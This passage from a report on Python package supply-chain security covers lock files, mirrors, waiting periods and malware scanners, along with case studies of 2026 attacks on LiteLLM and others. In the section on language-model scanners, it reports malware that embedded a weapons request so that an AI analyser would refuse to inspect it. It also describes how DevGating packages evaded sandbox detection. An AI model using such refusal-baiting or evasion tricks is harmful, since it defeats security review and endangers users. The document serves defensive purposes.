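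It therefore makes sense to check a file when recording its hash. After the March attack, the LiteLLM team downloaded every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, calculated its hash, searched it for signs of the known malware and compared its contents with the public source code. Few research groups could do that for hundreds of packages, but they can read the list of changes when they update a lock file, where an unfamiliar new package or an unexpected jump in version is easy to see. Updating one package at a time, which both uv and pip-compile allow, keeps the list short.

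Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. He et al. found that it made vulnerable and outdated dependencies more work to deal with, and many developers dislike it for this reason. In a 2020 survey that they cite, most npm developers favoured version ranges, while a later survey of security experts and developers ranked pinning among the three best-value protections against supply chain attacks. An old flaw in a plotting library on a cluster node probably matters little, but a LiteLLM proxy that accepts requests from the internet needs security fixes quickly, so its owner can't leave the lock file unchanged for a year.

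### Why research code is hard to lock

PyTorch deletes old nightly builds from its index, so a lock file that names one eventually stops working. The failure is safe, but the researcher has to choose a newer build and lock everything again, often while trying to get an old experiment running. Saving a copy of the wheel avoids this.

Lock files are harder to use for packages that run on a graphics card. Pip's hash list works well for a package like numpy, whose Windows and Linux wheels belong to one release on one index. PyTorch has a separate index for each platform, so a lock file made on a laptop may fail on the cluster or install a build that cannot use the graphics card. uv can record several PyTorch builds in one lock file, but only if the project specifies which index supplies each build.

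Code installed from a repository can't be hash-checked either, because there is no published file to hash. Pip normally refuses to combine hashed requirements with repository addresses or local directories, which rules out the common setup of installing a researcher's own project in editable form alongside its dependencies. Researchers can instead install the locked packages with hash checking, then add the repository code with `--no-deps`, which stops pip from fetching anything else the code requires. Naming a commit hash instead of a branch pins the repository code to one version.

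Building the repository code may still download build tools. Before pip 26.2, an ordinary constraints file, which lists permitted versions, could limit the versions of these tools. According to PyPA, such files no longer affect the separate environment in which pip builds packages, so anyone who relied on one has to move those limits to the `--build-constraint` option.

Some tools ignore the project's pins and choose package versions themselves, as uvx did on Callum McMahon's machine. The same happens when a notebook begins with a plain `pip install`, or when a researcher adds a package to a locked environment by hand.

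Release pipelines need pinning too. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff promised to pin the packages and workflow steps in LiteLLM's pipeline to verified hashes.

A research environment may contain software from several sources. For example, conda, which also installs non-Python software, might supply the CUDA libraries, while pip supplies the Python packages and the cluster's administrators supply the compiler. A lock file from one package manager usually doesn't cover software installed another way.

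### What the tools support

| Tool | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| pip, with hashes in a requirements file | Refuses anything unlisted, unpinned or unhashed | Hard to combine with repository code |
| `pip lock` | Writes a lock file in the standard format | Experimental, and valid only for the current Python version and platform |
| uv | Writes a lock file with hashes and checks them on installation | Accepts packages without a hash by default |
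| conda | Lists the exact package files in an environment, with hashes | Leaves out packages that pip installed |

uv checks hashes if they are present and ignores their absence, so a requirements file with one forgotten hash would fail in pip but install in uv. The option `--require-hashes` makes uv as strict as pip, and it then refuses packages from Git repositories. Pip has moved the other way by adding `--no-require-hashes` in version 26.2, which checks the hashes that are there and lets everything else through. This helps people who need repository code, but an attacker could get in through any of the unchecked packages.

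conda's built-in list can record MD5 hashes, an older type that pip rejects to avoid giving "a false sense of security". The separate tool conda-lock also records SHA-256 hashes. Pixi, a newer tool that uses conda's packages, can lock conda and PyPI packages in one file.

Each of these tools originally had its own format. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a shared format, `pylock.toml`, which Python's developers accepted in March 2025. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for every wheel and source distribution, and an exact commit for repository code. An installer must check a wheel's size and hash, and must not switch to a different wheel that the index now offers. This rule would stop an attacker who added a file to an old release, even on an index without PyPI's 14-day limit.

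The format can also record the identities in a package's attestations. A tool that updates a lock file could use them to warn when a new release lacks its usual attestation, which is the check that PyPI hoped for after the Ultralytics attack.

Support for the new `pylock.toml` lock file format is still incomplete. uv can export its lock file to this format, with hashes and upload times, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to create a pylock.toml lockfile* shows. Pip has been able to write these files since version 25.1, according to Real Python, and to install from them since 26.1. PyPA calls the installation feature experimental and warns that it may change or disappear.

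### How many projects pin

Nobody seems to have measured how many machine learning projects pin by hash. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 380 repositories that accompany published research on prediction models, about half in Python and half in R. Only 37.6% listed their dependencies, and 21.6% put any limit on versions. A repository that records no versions can't pin by hash, so at most about a fifth did, and probably far fewer, because a minimum version also counts as a limit.

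Adding a lock file to an existing Python project can be difficult. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that automatic lock file generation succeeded for 42 (19%) of 220 Python projects that use the package manager Poetry. The success rate was 96% for projects in Rust, a language with one official package manager. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) also reports that developers often struggle to maintain and interpret lock files.

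PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version, which is the closest thing to a measure of everyday practice. The rest may have used a lock file, an exact version or an old upper limit on the version, and download counts can't show how many checked a hash.

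## Internal mirrors, allowlists and waiting periods

A lock file keeps people on chosen versions, but it doesn't help anyone choose them well, and many installs happen without one. An organisation can control installs in one place by running an internal mirror, its own package index with copies of public packages. The mirror can serve only approved packages (an allowlist) or hold back new releases for a time (a waiting period). After the agent-framework attack in November 2026, Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that teams should start by installing from a mirror of approved versions.

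### From a request to a file

An administrator puts the mirror's address in pip's settings in place of PyPI's. When a researcher then types `pip install numpy`, the install goes like this:

1. Pip requests the list of numpy's files from the mirror.
2. The mirror takes the list from its own records or fetches the current one from PyPI, and removes any files that its rules forbid.
3. Pip picks the best version on the list it receives and requests that file.
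4. If the mirror has a copy of the file, it sends the copy. Otherwise it downloads the file from PyPI, stores it and passes it on.
5. Pip does the same for each dependency.

Some mirrors remove a forbidden release from the list of available versions, so pip installs an older one and the researcher may not notice. Others leave the release on the list but refuse the download. The install then fails, which is more annoying but shows the researcher that a rule blocked it.

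The simplest mirrors have no rules and copy whatever people request. They save bandwidth and keep working when PyPI is down, but they also copy malicious releases. They can keep a malicious release in use for longer, because a mirror may still serve its stored copy after PyPI has withdrawn the original. After an attack on durabletask, another Microsoft package, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advised companies to delete the malicious files from pip's cache and from Artifactory, Nexus and CodeArtifact, which companies use to run mirrors.

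A mirror with an allowlist serves only approved packages, which stops most mistyped and invented names. However, the allowlist has to approve particular versions. A mirror that approved `litellm` by name would have served the malicious 1.82.8 on 24 March 2026, while one that approved only 1.82.6 would have refused it. The allowlist also has to specify where each package comes from. An administrator who approved torchtriton because PyTorch needed it, without tying it to PyTorch's index, could have let in the counterfeit from PyPI.

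Anyone who controls the mirror can send code to every machine that installs from it, so the mirror needs as much protection as a release pipeline. If an intruder altered a file on the mirror, a lock file with hashes recorded before the break-in would expose the change.

### Who approves packages, and how researchers get round them

A security or IT team usually writes the mirror's rules and decides on requests. AI developers have published little about how their mirrors work. The closest documented practice is OpenAI's use of a setting that refuses very new releases. Two employees' computers still lacked that setting when the TanStack malware reached them.

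*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) followed 584 Python packages that a large software company used in some of its products. They had 1,596 releases in 37 days, or about 43 a day. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each before approving it would need about seven hours a day. A laboratory could reduce this work by reviewing only the releases it wants to adopt, but machine learning researchers tend to want the new ones.

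A workable system therefore approves most updates automatically, for example when a release is a week old, has its usual attestation and passes a malware scan. A person decides on new packages and exceptions. Automatic approval takes minutes, but a request to a person waits in a queue, sometimes over a weekend for a package that a researcher wants to try once.

Researchers can get around a slow process in many ways. They can put PyPI's address back on the command line, install from a GitHub repository, copy the package's source into their own project, start from a container image that already includes it, or move the work to a hosted notebook or personal laptop. The security team then knows less than before, because the mirror's records no longer show what people have installed. Adding PyPI as an extra index is especially risky because it brings back dependency confusion.

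Blocking direct connections to PyPI removes the easiest way to bypass an internal mirror and fits with other limits on outgoing traffic, but most researchers still need GitHub, where they can also get packages. Letting them install anything immediately in a container with no credentials, shared storage or access to model weights probably works better. Slow approval then delays only the package's move to a machine where it could do serious harm if it were malicious.

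### How a waiting period works

PyPI records each file's upload time. With a waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, the installer or mirror ignores every file younger than a set age. Giving a new file a high version number doesn't get it past this rule, because attackers can't choose the upload time. Since the rule checks the age of each file, it also covers a malicious file added to an old release.

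Willison tried the feature in pip 26.1 three days after publishing version 0.31 of LLM, a command-line tool. When he asked for a version at least four days old, pip installed 0.30. Users can make a three-day wait the default by adding `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` to pip's configuration file. The equivalent setting in uv is `exclude-newer`, and npm and several other JavaScript installers have similar settings.

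PyPI recommends applying the waiting period to the whole machine, so it covers every install without anyone having to remember it. A one-day wait in uv's machine-wide settings would have stopped uvx from fetching the malicious LiteLLM release for Callum McMahon's plugin.

Each installer needs its own waiting-period setting, and versions of pip older than 26.0 normally ignore settings they don't recognise. A new virtual environment with an old copy of pip could therefore install brand-new releases without a warning. Enforcing the wait on the mirror avoids this problem.

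A waiting period works poorly for nightly builds, since people install them to get the latest changes. A laboratory can exempt PyTorch's own index and still apply the wait to everything from PyPI. That would have been enough to stop the counterfeit torchtriton package, which was on PyPI. The wait does not cover code installed from a repository, because that code has no upload time on an index.

### What a wait would have stopped

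A malicious release gets past a waiting period only if it is still available when it reaches the required age. The table compares the known cases with waits of one, three and seven days.

| Malicious release | How long people could install it | Who noticed it | Waits that would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Unclear | Seven days |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Probably under a day per version | Users | Probably all three |
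| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | A victim | All three |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | People whose reports PyPI trusts | All three |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| mistralai, May 2026 | About 3 hours | Unclear | All three |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Security companies | All three |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes | Security companies | All three |
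| DevGating packages, September to December 2026 | Weeks, with some still available on 2 December | A security company | None |

The times for telnyx and the March attack on LiteLLM come from PyPI, and those for agent-framework come from TechRadar. A one-day wait would also have covered Telnyx's own, longer estimate.

A one-day wait would have blocked at least five of the nine cases, and probably Ultralytics too. Extending the wait to three days would have helped only with torchtriton, by protecting people until the counterfeit turned three days old on 28 December. They could still have received it during the next two days. A seven-day wait would have blocked it completely.

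The table makes waiting periods look more effective than they are because it mostly lists attacks that were caught quickly. Attackers can also adapt. If most people waited a week, an attacker could publish code that does nothing for its first eight days. People would still have time to read the code, but test-running the package during that week would not reveal the attack.

William Woodruff, whose 2025 article popularised the term "dependency cooldown", claimed only that waiting periods stop most of the highly visible attacks with many victims. The evidence from 2026 supports this claim. For a research group with no mirror or security staff, a wait of a few days is probably the best protection for the effort, since it takes one line in a settings file.

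### Security fixes that arrive late

The usual objection to waiting periods is that they also delay security fixes. Willison points out that an attacker could exploit the flaw during every hour of delay. The risk depends on the machine. Delaying a fix for three days is usually acceptable on a notebook that accepts no outside connections, but it may not be on a LiteLLM proxy that is open to the internet.

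A waiting period can exempt security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates to a project's dependencies, ignore the waiting period for security updates by default, according to PyPI. Someone installing by hand can set the wait to zero for a single command, but should name the exact version they want so that they don't also let in a newer release that nobody has checked.

Exemptions from a waiting period give attackers an opening, because people rushing to fix a problem install releases they would otherwise have left for a few days. Ultralytics' first replacement release, for example, was malicious too. Before overriding a wait, it is worth checking that a public vulnerability database lists both the flaw and the version that fixes it. A release announcement isn't enough, since an intruder could have written it.

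People recovering from a package attack usually need a version older than the compromised one. The safe choice was LiteLLM 1.82.6 in March and agent-framework 1.26.0 in November. Both were already on PyPI, so a waiting period would not have delayed anyone's recovery.

### If everybody waited

A harder objection to waiting periods is that somebody has to install a malicious release before anyone can find out what it does. The March attack on LiteLLM supports this. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), McMahon raised the first alarm because a bug in the malware had crashed his machine. PyPI received 13 reports. If everyone had waited three days to install the release, that crash would not have happened that day.

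Other cases suggest that the search for malware doesn't depend on victims. Security companies caught both the October release of LiteLLM and the malicious versions of agent-framework. Examining new releases is their business, so they have no reason to wait. Their scanners even pick up new packages that nobody has a reason to want. The package that Claude published during a test ran on a security company's scanner within an hour (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*).

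If everyone waited three days before installing new releases, the total number of victims should not increase, even if nobody looked for malware in the meantime. The first victims would appear three days after publication instead of on the first day, and the attack would then be discovered much as it is now. If a scanner or reviewer found the malware during the wait, there would be fewer victims. The main drawback is that a project might learn later that somebody had stolen its publishing credentials.

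A waiting period is most useful when new releases are being checked, which software increasingly does. It is not known whether a scanner would have caught the March malware without McMahon's crash.

### Why most alarms are false

Some scanners search a package's code for suspicious features. Others run the package in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and record what it does. Two measures of a scanner's accuracy are the share of malicious packages it catches and the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake.

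PyPI began a trial of automatic scanning in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it produced too many false alarms. Even a scanner that classifies most packages correctly can produce too many false alarms, because malware is rare. Montaruli and colleagues collected 91,949 releases from PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025 and identified 216 as malicious, or about 23 in every 10,000.

GuardDog is a free scanner that works by fixed rules. In a test by Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, it caught 85.4% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged 206 of 2,500 harmless ones, or 8.2%. Applied to 10,000 releases on PyPI, those rates would give these results:

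1. About 23 releases are malicious, and GuardDog catches 20 of them.
2. The other 9,977 are harmless, and GuardDog flags about 822 of them.
3. It therefore raises about 842 alarms, of which 20, or 2.4%, are genuine.

PyPI receives about 10,000 releases every four days. Checking 842 alarms at a minute each would take 14 hours, while PyPI's maintainers have said they can spare about 20 minutes a week.

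### Scanner results on real releases

Montaruli and colleagues built a scanner that learns from examples. It counts features of a package's code, such as network calls and encoded text, and lets users set a limit on false alarms. The team ran it on the releases from spring 2025 with several such limits.

| Limit on false alarms | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were genuine |
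|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |

At the strictest of these settings, the scanner raised fewer than five alarms a day for the whole of PyPI, and about half were correct. Montaruli and colleagues argue that PyPI's maintainers have time to review that many. The scanner also missed 124 malicious releases, more than half of the total.

A company can accept a higher false alarm rate because it uses only a small part of PyPI. For the 1,596 releases from the software company's list, the scanner with the 10% limit raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. None of those releases was malicious, so the trial couldn't test whether the scanner would catch a hijacked package.

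Scanners can perform much worse in practice than in tests. With the false-alarm limit at 1%, the scanner caught about 95% of malicious packages in a standard research collection, but only 69% among 122,398 releases that arrived on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. Montaruli and colleagues also rewrote the malicious test packages to hide suspicious text and function calls, and the detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training the scanner on disguised examples raised it to 87%, but the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training.

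Even the figures for live releases are probably too favourable. Montaruli and colleagues counted a release as malicious only if a public database listed it or they confirmed an alarm from their own scanners, so undetected malware counted as harmless.

### Scanners that use language models

Newer scanners use language models to work out what code is for. Toda and Mori's CHASE divides this work among several agents, which can decode hidden text and look up the web addresses they find. In a test with 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages, it caught 492 of the malicious ones at the first attempt and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished checking, a rate of 0.08%.

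At the same rates, CHASE would catch about 213 of the 216 malicious releases among the 91,949 from spring 2025 and raise about 74 false alarms, so roughly three alarms in four would be genuine. The typical analysis took four and a half minutes, but one graphics processor ran ten at once, so it could check all those releases in about a month. That much computing is affordable, but Montaruli and colleagues' experience suggests that the detection rate would fall on live releases.

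To save time, CHASE opened only a package's `setup.py`, its `__init__.py` and the Python files that `__init__.py` imports. An earlier study had found that 87.6% of malicious packages ran their code through `setup.py` or `__init__.py`. As tested, CHASE would not have opened the startup hook in LiteLLM 1.82.8. This is a serious gap because many of the 2026 attacks used startup hooks.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, studied the mistakes of four existing scanners, extracted 304 patterns of behaviour that help to separate malicious code from harmless code, and had a language model judge the unclear cases. They report 99.5% accuracy and two false alarms, compared with 1,927 to 2,117 false alarms for existing tools. About half of the packages in their main test were malicious, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on PyPI, where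 almost every release is harmless. The scanner also found 219 previously unreported malicious packages, which PyPI confirmed, and this is better evidence that it is useful.

Attackers have begun to target scanners that use language models. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud 'Hades' variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes malware that infected genuine bioinformatics packages in 2026. Its code began with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that a language model would refuse to analyze it. Socket, which found the malware, pointed out that ordinary scanning rules still worked. If a model refuses to analyze a package, the scanner should hold the package rather than treat it as clean.

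Some of the Hades packages hid the malicious step in a compiled file, which a scanner that reads only Python code would miss. Malware can also try to detect when it is being tested. According to Upwind (2026), the malicious durabletask releases ran only on Linux, blocked some researchers' requests to the attackers' server and checked the processor for signs of a sandbox.

### DevGating

On 2 December 2026, the security company Island described a campaign whose packages did nothing harmful unless they ran inside something that looked like a real project. Island calls this technique "DevGating". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the campaign began on 25 September and used eight packages in four waves.

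The packages were working utilities, including one for reading email. The malicious part worked like this:

1. The attacker divided the harmful code between two packages and published them from separate accounts, so neither contained the whole attack.
2. The attacker encrypted the code that the packages would run. The key was the name of another Python module, which the packages looked for among the modules already loaded in the same process.
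3. A sandbox that imported only the suspicious package had not loaded that module. The code stayed encrypted and the test recorded nothing unusual.
4. In a real project, other parts of the program had usually loaded the module already. The packages could then decrypt the code and run it.
5. The code installed a startup hook that remained after somebody uninstalled the package, and later fetched more code from a web service.

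Earlier malware had used details of the victim's machine as a key, but Island had not seen any that took the key from code the victim had already loaded. Island counted eight methods of avoiding detection, aimed at human reviewers as well as software.

A seven-day wait would not have helped. Every package had been on PyPI for more than two weeks when Island published its findings, and those that Island had reported to PyPI the day before were still available. The attacker also updated one of them on 1 December, adding new features and keeping the same malicious code. Anyone whose waiting period blocked the update would have installed the older malicious version instead.

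The campaign seems to have been small. Each package had at most a few hundred downloads by 16 November, and Island did not know who had installed the two latest packages or whether the necessary module was loaded when they did. An allowlist would have been more likely than a scanner to block the packages, since a laboratory that has an approved way to read email has little reason to approve an unknown package for it.

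Island recommends reviewing a new package together with its dependencies, and testing it with common libraries already loaded. A laboratory can do better by copying the environment it plans to use, built from its own lock file, placing fake credentials in the usual locations, and testing the package there. Reviewers should also treat a compiled or pickle file in a small utility as code, and ask why the utility needs it.

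A clean test result can also go out of date without a new release. An earlier wave installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine, while the latest one fetched only a harmless placeholder. The attacker could replace that placeholder at any time, even after the package had passed its tests.
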